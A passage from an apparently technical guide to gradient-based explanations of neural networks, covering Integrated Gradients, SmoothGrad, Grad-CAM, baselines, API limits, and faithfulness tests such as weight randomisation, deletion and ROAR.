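A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784 values and needs 785 queries. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is 268,203 and it needs 268,204 queries. With the parameters, one forward and one backward pass give the slopes in either case. For a smooth model, changing one feature at a time also takes d + 1 queries, but the resulting slopes are only approximate.

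The count assumes that the user wants every slope and knows nothing about them in advance. It is also a minimum, because it assumes that all the queries fall in one linear region, which the user cannot see. A user who accepts a coarser answer could divide the colour image into 169 patches of 23 by 23 pixels, change all the values in a patch together, and get one combined slope for each patch with 170 queries.

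### Methods that need the internals in principle

Some explanation methods that resemble gradients depend on more than the function the model computes, so no number of queries is enough to calculate them. Grad-CAM, which explains image classifiers, uses the activations of the last convolutional layer. These form a stack of small maps, called channels. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations and multiplies the map by that average. It then adds the maps together and usually sets negative values to zero.

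The function alone does not determine those activations. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that shows why:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), both output 1 and have the gradient (1, −1). But the hidden unit fed by x1 has the value 3 in f and 2 in g. Multiplying activation by gradient, as Grad-CAM does, therefore gives that unit a score of 3 in f and 2 in g.

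Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and so on down to the features. In the simplest version, the shares are proportional to weight times activation. For f at (3, 1), the contributions to the output unit are 3 and −1, so the output of 1 divides into 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. For g, the contributions are 2 and −1, and the attribution is (2, −1). Sundararajan and colleagues use these networks to show that LRP and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value at a baseline, both break implementation invariance.

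One form of LRP depends only on the function a ReLU network computes. Covert and Lee describe a rule that divides by a total that includes the unit's constant, plus a small number ε to avoid division by zero. As ε shrinks toward zero, the rule gives (3, −1) for both f and g, which is Gradient × Input. The rule reduces to Gradient × Input in the same way for ReLU networks in general.

Guided backpropagation changes step 3 of the backward pass so that a slope passes through a ReLU only if the unit is on and the slope is positive. In the worked network at (2, 0.5), this removes the slope of −2 for h2 and changes the result from (1, 7) to (3, 3). In the network f, raising x2 lowers the output whenever x1 is above 1 and x2 is between 0 and x1 − 1, yet Sundararajan and colleagues show that guided backpropagation gives x2 a score of zero for every input. It can also give different results for two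 programs that compute the same function. At t = −1, it returns 1 for a program that outputs t directly and 0 for one that computes ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) treats this dependence as a defect, since the attribution may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure. That is surely right for a refused applicant, because swapping f for g would not change any decision. But the dependence is not a defect for an engineer who wants to know what a particular hidden layer contributes, because that question is about the implementation.

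### What an API reply leaves recoverable

For methods that depend only on the function, the limit is what the API returns.

| Reply | What queries can recover | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | Slopes of the log-odds for every pair of classes, exact within a linear region | Slopes of single logits |
| Rounded probabilities | A range for each slope | Effects of very small changes |
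| Top label only | The decision boundary, and the relative sizes of the slopes there | The overall size of the slopes |
| Text only | How often each answer occurs, if answers vary between repeats | Slopes, except at great expense |

Rounding an API's output removes information about the model's slope, as the lender's model from the first section shows. Its logit is 2 × income − 3 × debt, and the refused applicant's probability is 0.076, which an API that rounds to two decimals returns as 0.08. Raising income by 0.01 moves the true probability to 0.077, but the API still returns 0.08, so income appears to have no effect. If income rises by a whole unit, the API returns 0.38. Since the first probability could be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.085, and the second anywhere from 0.375 to 0.385, these outputs only show that the slope of the log-odds on income, which is actually 2, lies between 1.87 and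 2.04.

A large step therefore overcomes the rounding, but only because this model is linear. In a network with small linear regions, a step large enough to change the rounded output may also leave the region. Rounding loses the most information about the log-odds when the model is confident. If the two probabilities round to 1.00 and 0.00, the log-odds could be any number above about 5.3.

If the lender sees only "approved" or "refused", it can still search for where the decision flips. At an income of 1 it flips at a debt of 2/3, and at an income of 2 it flips at a debt of 4/3. One unit of income therefore offsets two thirds of a unit of debt, so the slopes are in the ratio 2 to −3. The lender can't tell how large the slopes are, because a model with the logit 4 × income − 6 × debt would make the same decisions. For a nonlinear model, a ratio found this way describes the model at the decision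 boundary, which may be far from the applicant.

A generative model that answers in words reveals only a label if it always gives the same answer to the same input. If it samples its answers at random, their probabilities can be estimated by repeating the query. Suppose it approved this applicant 7.6% of the time. Increasing income by 0.01 would raise that rate by 0.14 percentage points, and it would take about 36,000 repeats of a single input to reduce the sampling error to that size. Some vendors return log-probabilities along with the text, but language models present a further problem because their inputs are words, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

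### Why providers withhold the parameters

Cong and colleagues attribute the withholding of parameters to commercial secrecy. The counting argument shows that detailed replies can also reveal the parameters. The coefficients that explain the lender's refusal are the provider's whole model, apart from a constant. Three exact replies are enough to recover the model, and anyone could then reproduce every future score without paying. A provider that fears copying therefore has the same reason to round its probabilities or return only labels as it has to withhold the parameters.

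The argument is much weaker for a deep network, where one gradient reveals the slopes in only one of what may be thousands of linear regions. Commercial secrecy is a good reason for such a provider to withhold the weights, but a poor reason to refuse to run a single backward pass for an applicant.

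## Choosing the output to differentiate and the gradient method

Anyone running a backward pass, whether the provider or a customer who holds the parameters, must first choose which output to differentiate. For a classifier, this could be the logit of a class, its probability, or the log-odds between two classes, and their gradients can give different explanations of the same prediction. The user must then decide whether to report the gradient at the input or add up gradients over a range of inputs, and what to do if the result looks like noise.

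### Logit, probability or log-odds

Many explanations use the gradient of a single logit, which is risky. Suppose the lender's provider builds its credit model with two logits instead of one:

approve = 2 × income − 3 × debt

refuse = 0

Softmax turns these into the same probabilities as before. Now add 3 × debt to both:

approve = 2 × income

refuse = 3 × debt

The difference between the logits has not changed, so each applicant's probability and decision stay the same. But the gradient of the approval logit has changed from (2, −3) to (2, 0), so debt now seems irrelevant to approval. Adding 10 × debt to both logits instead would give (2, 7), and debt would seem to help.

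Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this works with any function of the input. Let f_i be the logit of class i, and add the same function g(x) to every logit. The new probability of class i is

e^(f_i + g) / Σ_j e^(f_j + g) = (e^g · e^(f_i)) / (e^g · Σ_j e^(f_j)) = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j),

which is the old probability. The gradient of the logit, however, becomes ∇f_i + ∇g. Setting g = h − f_i turns the logit of class i into h, for any function h at all, so its gradient can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

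The log-odds are immune. For class c against class c′ they are

(f_c + g) − (f_c′ + g) = f_c − f_c′,

so g cancels, and it cancels from the gradient too.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They added up the activations in the top-left corner of the network's last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10, and added the result to every logit. The altered network returns the same probabilities as the original for every image. Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the top-left corner, whether the network had recognised a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities were the same as the original network's. Further training would not remove the alteration, because it has no effect on the training loss. They showed only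 a few images and used Grad-CAM instead of plain input gradients, but the same algebra applies to both. Someone who can edit a model in a public repository could make such a change, and nobody would notice it from the predictions.

In ordinary networks, logit gradients tend to highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation based on reading a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, which measures how typical an image is of its class. Ordinary training may bring this density close to that of real images, although nothing in the loss requires it. In their experiments, gradients had more structure and explanatory power when training improved the match, and less when training worsened it. If this explanation is right, a logit gradient partly describes what the class looks like rather than how the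 model tells it apart from other classes.

Probabilities avoid the problem of the added function but bring another. Let p be the probability of a class and L = log(p / (1 − p)) its log-odds against all the other classes together. By the chain rule,

∇p = p(1 − p) · ∇L and ∇log p = (1 − p) · ∇L.

All three gradients point in the same direction, so at any input they rank the features identically and differ only in scale, which can become tiny. The refused applicant has a probability of 0.076, and the gradient of the probability is (0.14, −0.21). For an applicant with an income of 4 and no debt, the probability is 0.9997 and its gradient is only (0.0007, −0.0010), although the slopes of the log-odds are still 2 and −3. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which studies how to trace predictions back to training data, derives the same factor of 1 − p for language models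 and recommends the log-odds for tokens that a model predicts with confidence.

The shrinkage matters most when a method combines gradients from several inputs, because the inputs where the model is confident then count for less. This probably explains a result in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023). Replacing the probability with its logarithm made almost no visible difference to Grad-CAM, which uses one input, but changed a variant that combines gradients from a series of inputs.

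Sources disagree on whether to differentiate logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas favour logits for methods like Grad-CAM, whose gradients vanish when the model is confident, and probabilities for methods that accumulate gradients along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which scores explanations by how well they recover a planted trigger, found the reverse for both groups. The log-odds are a better default than either, since they don't change when the same function is added to every logit, and their gradients don't shrink merely because the model is confident.

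With more than two classes, the user also has to choose which rival to compare with the predicted class. L weights each rival by its probability, whereas decision features weight them all equally. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, an equal average mostly describes how the predicted class differs from unlikely classes. Choosing one rival, such as the runner-up, gives a clearer comparison. It also keeps the explanation exact for ReLU networks, because the log-odds between two classes are linear within each region, while L generally is not.

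### Slope at the input or total contribution

A feature can have influenced the output even if the slope is near zero. The logistic function, sigmoid(x), rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.99995 at x = 10, where its slope is about 0.000045. It has saturated, meaning that it has flattened out after rising, like the curved score 1 − e^(−5x) in the first section.

Switching to the log-odds solves the problem in this case, because the log-odds of sigmoid(x) are x, which has a slope of 1 everywhere, but it does not prevent saturation inside a network. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, and it remains zero however the output is transformed.

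Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of 0, the sigmoid's average slope between 0 and 10 is about 0.05, so the attribution is about 0.5. The function that flattens at 1 has an average slope of 0.5 between 0 and 2, so the attribution is 1.

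The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i over the features. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output, and integrating each feature's term separately gives that feature's attribution.

The two-unit network from the earlier sections illustrates the calculation. Its score is 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0) and 7.5 at (3, 1). On the straight line from the baseline to (3, 1), the gradient is (−2, 4) for the first quarter and (1, 7) for the rest, so the average slopes are 0.25 and 6.25. Multiplying them by the distances, 3 and 1, gives the attributions (0.75, 6.25), which add up to 7, the difference between the two scores.

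Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and each point needs its own backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in output, and using more points if they do not.

Passing this check shows that the sum is accurate, but not how well the method divided it among the features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is one prediction and a separate unknown score for every feature, so infinitely many attributions fit. Take the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the straight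 line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose example this is, call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They justify the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Sarpong and Commey note that Guided Integrated Gradients, which bends the path to avoid noisy or flat stretches, lacks this guarantee.

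The approximation that needs the least computation is Gradient × Input, which is equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and the gradient taken at a single point, the input. At (3, 1) it gives (3, 7). These add up to 10, although the score is 7.5, because the method applies the slopes at the input all the way back to zero.

A refused applicant still needs the slopes to learn what to change, but needs the contributions to learn why their score is lower than someone else's.

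### Choosing the baseline

In Integrated Gradients, the baseline is the applicant used for comparison. For a linear score, each feature's attribution is the slope times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. The refused applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 1.5 in standardised units. Compared with the average applicant, who is at (0, 0), the attributions are 2 for income and −4.5 for debt. Compared with an approved applicant who has a debt of 0.5 and the same income, the attributions are −3 for debt and 0 for income, because the incomes do not differ. Both explanations are correct relative to their own baselines.

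*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it specifies the question the explanation answers. It also warns about baselines that could never occur, such as an average state that the physical system never enters. The line from such a baseline to the input starts in a region where training has not constrained the model's gradients.

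Images and text have no obvious value for an absent feature. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero, such as a black image, or an all-zero embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) for text. But if a classifier recognises a black ball on a white background, every pixel of the ball equals the black baseline and gets an attribution of zero. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) make this objection to multiplying gradients by pixel values.

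The choice of baseline can affect results as much as the choice of method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet images using DiffID, a measure on which higher is better. The score was 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an image of the average colour, and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input.

Tests that delete pixels need their own baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine which method scores best. For a linear model, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are among the best possible methods when the test replaces pixels with zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are the best when the test uses uniform noise instead.

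A user who can't defend any single baseline can use Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a data set, usually the training data. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the results as more stable in practice. The attributions explain how the prediction differs from the average prediction on that data set. For the lender, a sample of all applicants and a sample of approved applicants would still give different attributions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists alternatives that optimise the baseline, blur the input step by step or choose a different path.

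### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

On photographs, a plain gradient often looks like scattered specks. Smilkov and colleagues looked for the cause by following the slopes of a single pixel along a short line between two images that look identical to a person. The slopes changed sharply along the way, although the network classified every image on the line correctly. They proposed averaging them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

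SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k),

where each ε_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They suggest setting σ to between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change after 50 copies.

They inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. This visual comparison is evidence of plausibility, and they acknowledge that the specks might faithfully describe the network.

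SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the model. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, with enough copies, the average gradient over noisy copies of an input x equals the gradient of a function whose value at x is the model's mean output over all such copies. In the two-unit network at (3, 1), with σ = 0.5, the hidden unit h2 is on for about 81% of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives (1.37, 6.26), compared with the plain gradient's (1, 7). The smoothed function's score is 7.27, compared with the network's 7.5.

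This can make the explanation more or less faithful, depending on the change in the input. If x1 rises by 0.1, the network's score rises by 0.1. The plain gradient predicts this exactly, while SmoothGrad predicts 0.14. If x1 falls by 1.5, the score falls by 2.5. The plain gradient predicts a fall of 1.5 and SmoothGrad a fall of 2.06, so SmoothGrad is closer. A sensible σ is therefore about the size of the changes the user cares about, which may not be the σ that gives the cleanest picture.

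The choice of σ has a large effect. *SAM* (2020) compared maps made with σ = 0.2 to maps of the same images made with σ = 0.1 and 0.3. The maps differed greatly for ordinary networks but were much more consistent for networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs.

Some implementations average the absolute values of the slopes, which often gives clearer pictures. Sarpong and Commey show that the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model. For example, if a slope is +5 for half of the noisy copies and −5 for the other half, the smoothed output is flat and the signed average is correctly 0, but the average of the absolute values is 5.

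### Whether the fine detail belongs to the model

Two studies of image networks disagree about the specks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat them as real. ReLU networks change slope abruptly, which appears in the gradient as differences between neighbouring pixels. The researchers measure a map's complexity by its expected frequency, an average that rises with the amount of fine detail. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance, summed over the training data, between the model's gradient and the gradient of the smoother substitute that a method in effect explains. Since the substitute is rarely available, they estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency.

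| Method | ReLU network: complexity (gap) | ResNet-50: complexity (gap) | Vision transformer: complexity (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

The ReLU network was trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, while the other two networks came pretrained on the full set. In the ReLU network, SmoothGrad produces simpler maps but has the largest gap. In the vision transformer, it changes almost nothing. When the ReLU network was trained again with a smooth function in place of each ReLU, the complexity of its plain gradient fell to 0.202 with no gap. This helps developers who can still choose the architecture, but not people who have to explain a model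 already in use.

The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so "faithful" here means close to the plain gradient, and the table cannot show whether the plain gradient is itself faithful to larger changes. The estimate is also rough because expected frequency ignores position in the image. Shifting the whole plain gradient map ten pixels left, with the cut-off strip moved to the right edge, would leave the estimated gap at zero even though every score would be on the wrong pixel.

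Muzellec and colleagues treat much of the same detail as an artefact of max-pooling, a step that passes on only the largest value in each small block of units. Backpropagation then gives the unit with that value the whole gradient and its neighbours none, leaving a checkerboard pattern. An untrained network showed a similar excess of fine detail, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it, so the cause is the architecture rather than anything the network learned.

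Their remedy, FORGrad, splits the gradient into spatial frequencies, removes those above a cut-off, and recombines the rest. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness on a set of 1,280 images, measured by deleting and inserting pixels in order of importance. On 1,280 other images, with a ResNet-50 network, filtering raised the score of the plain gradient from 0.18 to 0.28, of Integrated Gradients from 0.24 to 0.31, and of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37. The score of VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, fell from 0.36 to 0.35. The black-box method RISE still scored highest, at 0.41, but it took 626 seconds to explain 100 images, while the filtered plain gradient took 0.89 seconds.

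Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off on this score, so the improvement is strong evidence only about this score. On another measure, which masks random sets of pixels and compares the fall in output with the attributions, the plain gradient's score went from 0.40 to 0.39. They say this measure favours maps with fine detail. That may be true, but the claim of greater faithfulness still depends largely on one kind of test.

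The two studies can be reconciled by considering the size of the change to the input. Max-pooling is part of the model, and it makes the output respond to a slight rise in the largest value in a block but not in its neighbours, so the checkerboard correctly describes very small changes. Masking a patch is a large change that can alter which value is largest, and the fine detail then predicts little. Filtering suits a user who wants to know which areas matter, but it misleads one who wants the exact slope for a pixel.

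### Shifting the inputs

Some methods give a different explanation when someone merely changes the scale on which the inputs are recorded. Suppose the provider starts recording debt on a scale that begins ten units higher, and adjusts the model to match:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 30.

The refused applicant's debt is now 11.5 instead of 1.5, but the score is still −2.5 and the slope on debt is still −3. However, the Gradient × Input attribution for debt changes from −4.5 to −34.5, and the explanation does not include the constant of 30 that offsets this change.

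Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested saliency methods on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained a network on pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the biases in the first layer. The two networks gave the same output for every digit and had identical plain gradients, but their Gradient × Input maps differed. Their Integrated Gradients maps also differed with a baseline of zero, because zero represents black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's. With a black baseline for each network, the Integrated Gradients maps agreed.

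They then broke that agreement by adding a checkered pattern to every image and adjusting the constants again. The pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline. SmoothGrad passed or failed whenever the method it averaged did.

These failures are a good reason to be careful with baselines, but a weaker objection to Integrated Gradients itself. If the baseline is shifted in the same way as the data, x − x′ stays the same and the network returns the same outputs at every point between the baseline and the input, so the attributions cannot change. In the checkered test, the matching baseline is a black image with the pattern added. Shifts of this kind therefore don't affect the attributions if the user defines the baseline by what it represents, such as "the average applicant", and converts it along with the data. Gradient × Input can't be corrected this way because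 its baseline is always zero.

### Questions and failures by method

Any method below the first three rows can use the log-odds of a named pair of classes as its output, and usually should.

| Choice | Question it answers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one logit | How does this class's raw score respond to a small change? | Adding the same function to every logit changes it but not the predictions |
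| Gradient of a probability | How does the probability respond to a small change? | Shrinks towards zero when the model is confident |
| Gradient of the log-odds | How does the balance between two classes respond to a small change? | Is zero wherever the network is flat, and can differ sharply between similar inputs |
| Gradient × Input | What would each feature contribute, measured from zero, if its slope never changed? | Gives nothing to features equal to zero, rarely adds up to the score, and changes if the inputs shift |
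| Integrated Gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline does each feature account for? | Depends on the baseline and the path, which may cross unrealistic inputs |
| Expected Gradients | How much of the difference from the average prediction on a data set does each feature account for? | Depends on the data set and needs many backward passes |
| SmoothGrad | How does the output respond on average to changes around the input? | Explains a smoothed model and depends on the noise level |
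| FORGrad | Which broad areas of an image have large slopes? | Discards detail that is correct for very small changes, and depends on a tuned cut-off |
| Grad-CAM | Which broad areas of an image support the class, according to the last convolutional layer? | Can differ between networks that compute the same function |

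## Testing whether a gradient explanation is faithful

Every method described so far returns scores for any network, even one that has learned nothing, so a user has to test whether the scores agree with the model. A user with access to the parameters can randomise the weights and see whether the explanation changes. Other tests delete features or retrain the network on altered data. These tests check different kinds of agreement, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

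### Randomising the parameters

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test that compares the map of scores for an image before and after replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. If the two maps are much the same, the original map cannot be showing anything the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of trained networks in two ways. The cascading version started at the output layer and worked down until the whole network was random. The other version randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. The largest network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which was randomised in 17 stages. The paper also tested small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

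The maps were compared using four measures of similarity. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, one calculated with the signs of the scores and one without. This correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The other two measures were SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and a comparison of the edges in the two maps.

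The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Grad-CAM's pass is not clear-cut, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were about as high as those of the two methods that failed.

With Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird in one photograph stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, and the pixel rankings stayed correlated when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input explains both results. Suppose three pixels have the values 9, 1 and 0, and the trained network's slopes are 1, −2 and 3. The products are 9, −2 and 0. If a random network has slopes of −2, 1 and −1, the products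 are −18, 1 and 0. Both maps rank the pixels in the same order if signs are ignored, because the brightest pixel dominates, but including the signs reverses the order.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no connection between images and their classes. The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the digit was still easy to see in the maps from Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps.

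Passing shows that the scores depend on the weights or the labels, but the scores can still be wrong. An explanation of the lender's model that swapped the two slopes, reporting −3 for income and 2 for debt, would pass because it would change whenever the weights changed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that a method can fail a randomization test because of the test images rather than a flaw in the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit. The right map for a trained network highlights that digit, but a random network may respond to it too, so even a sound method could return similar maps for both networks. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they usually show one object in the centre.

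They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should look different from a random network's map. For one task, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. For another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. For a third, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. On all these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation clearly differed between trained and random networks. Where an image contained several objects, the maps also highlighted the one that determined the label.

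Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, but their examples still show that guided backpropagation can respond to training. Its failure in 2018 is therefore not a reason to reject it for every task. It may still be unfaithful, since it can give a zero score to a feature that lowers the output. The examples also suggest that the randomisation test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass it on a suitable task.

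Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* that results for Integrated Gradients also differ between images and text. On Inception, an image model, leaving out the multiplication by the distance from the baseline roughly halved the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and randomised maps. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentiment, the scores changed as soon as randomisation began, with or without the multiplication. They advise users to compare maps with and without it.

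### Deleting features

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. With d features, the usual score is the area under the curve of outputs, which is their average over all the deletions:

deletion area = (1/d) × Σ_i f(x with its top i features replaced), for i = 1 to d.

In a deletion test, a low area under the output curve means that the output fell early. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the most important ones first, so a high area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) states that the standard replacement for image pixels is zero in deletion tests and a blurred copy of the image in insertion tests. It also shows that averaging over a random sample of the steps gives an unbiased estimate of the area, which helps with images that have tens of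 thousands of pixels.

The score 0.3·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.2·x3 equals 1 at the input (1, 5, 1). The plain gradient is (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), so it ranks x1 first and x2 last. Gradient × Input gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and ranks x2 first. The table shows the score after each deletion, for two ways of deleting a feature.

| Order of deletion | Set each feature to zero | Lower each feature by one unit |
|---|---|---|
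| Plain gradient: x1, x3, x2 | 0.7, 0.5, 0 (area 0.40) | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 (area 0.53) |
| Gradient × Input: x2, x1, x3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 (area 0.23) | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 (area 0.63) |

Gradient × Input scores better when deletion means setting a feature to zero, and the plain gradient scores better when it means lowering the feature by one unit. Neither method is wrong about the model. A good deletion score therefore shows only that a ranking suits one kind of change. It does not test the sizes of the attribution scores, because only their order affects the area under the deletion curve.

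In real networks, removing pixels also creates unnatural inputs. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. *Back to the Baseline* measured this on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 explanation methods and 11 ways of replacing pixels. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement. Rankings by insertion score were more stable, but this was because a method could score well just by making the image look normal quickly. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from the training data.

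No existing pixel replacement both removed the information in the original pixels and kept the image close to the training data. The network still confidently predicted a class for most images made entirely of replacement pixels. The proposed remedy is an artificial image that produces zero activation in the network's second-to-last layer. It improves the trade-off between the two goals, but creating it requires white-box access.

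A high insertion score can also be misleading about how the network works. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps for the insertion score and then examined the network's hidden computation. The selected pixels can be enough to produce a confident prediction even when the network computes it differently than it did for the full image. Blank black inputs can also produce high confidence.

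Softer deletions avoid some of the unnatural inputs. In one version for text, the tester keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and blanks out the rest. A sufficiency score then measures how well the kept words preserve the model's output. However, Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with higher attribution scores on average keeps more words, which can improve its result even if it picks them badly. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and achieved a sufficiency of 0.132, while the plain gradient kept 21 words and achieved 0.087.

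The correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words on average. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those scores. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 40% of them on average and the second only 22%. Raising the second method's scores to the power ½ makes them equal to the first method's scores, so both keep 40%.

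With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency of the nine methods on both language models that Huang and Chan tested. But on a companion measure, which removes the high-scoring words instead of keeping them, random scores still beat the plain gradient on one of the two models, by 0.499 to 0.490. Most methods did better than random scores only when the target share was above one half.

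### Retraining and DiffROAR

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR, as another remedy for unnatural inputs. ROAR masks the pixels that an explanation ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the masked images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Masked images are normal inputs for the new network, so a fall in accuracy reflects lost information. Several methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than ranking pixels at random.

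Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, extended the test because ROAR checks only one end of the ranking. If large slopes mark important pixels, a network trained on the pixels with the largest slopes should beat one trained on the pixels with the smallest slopes. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%.

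To compute the score, researchers train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients. They then make two masked data sets, one that keeps the top k% of pixels and one that keeps the bottom k%, and train a new network of the same architecture on each. The score is the accuracy of the network trained on the top pixels minus the accuracy of the one trained on the bottom pixels. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful.

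Shah and colleagues compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to cause errors.

| Data set | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive for every k below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | No better than random for most k | Positive |
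| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten groups) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

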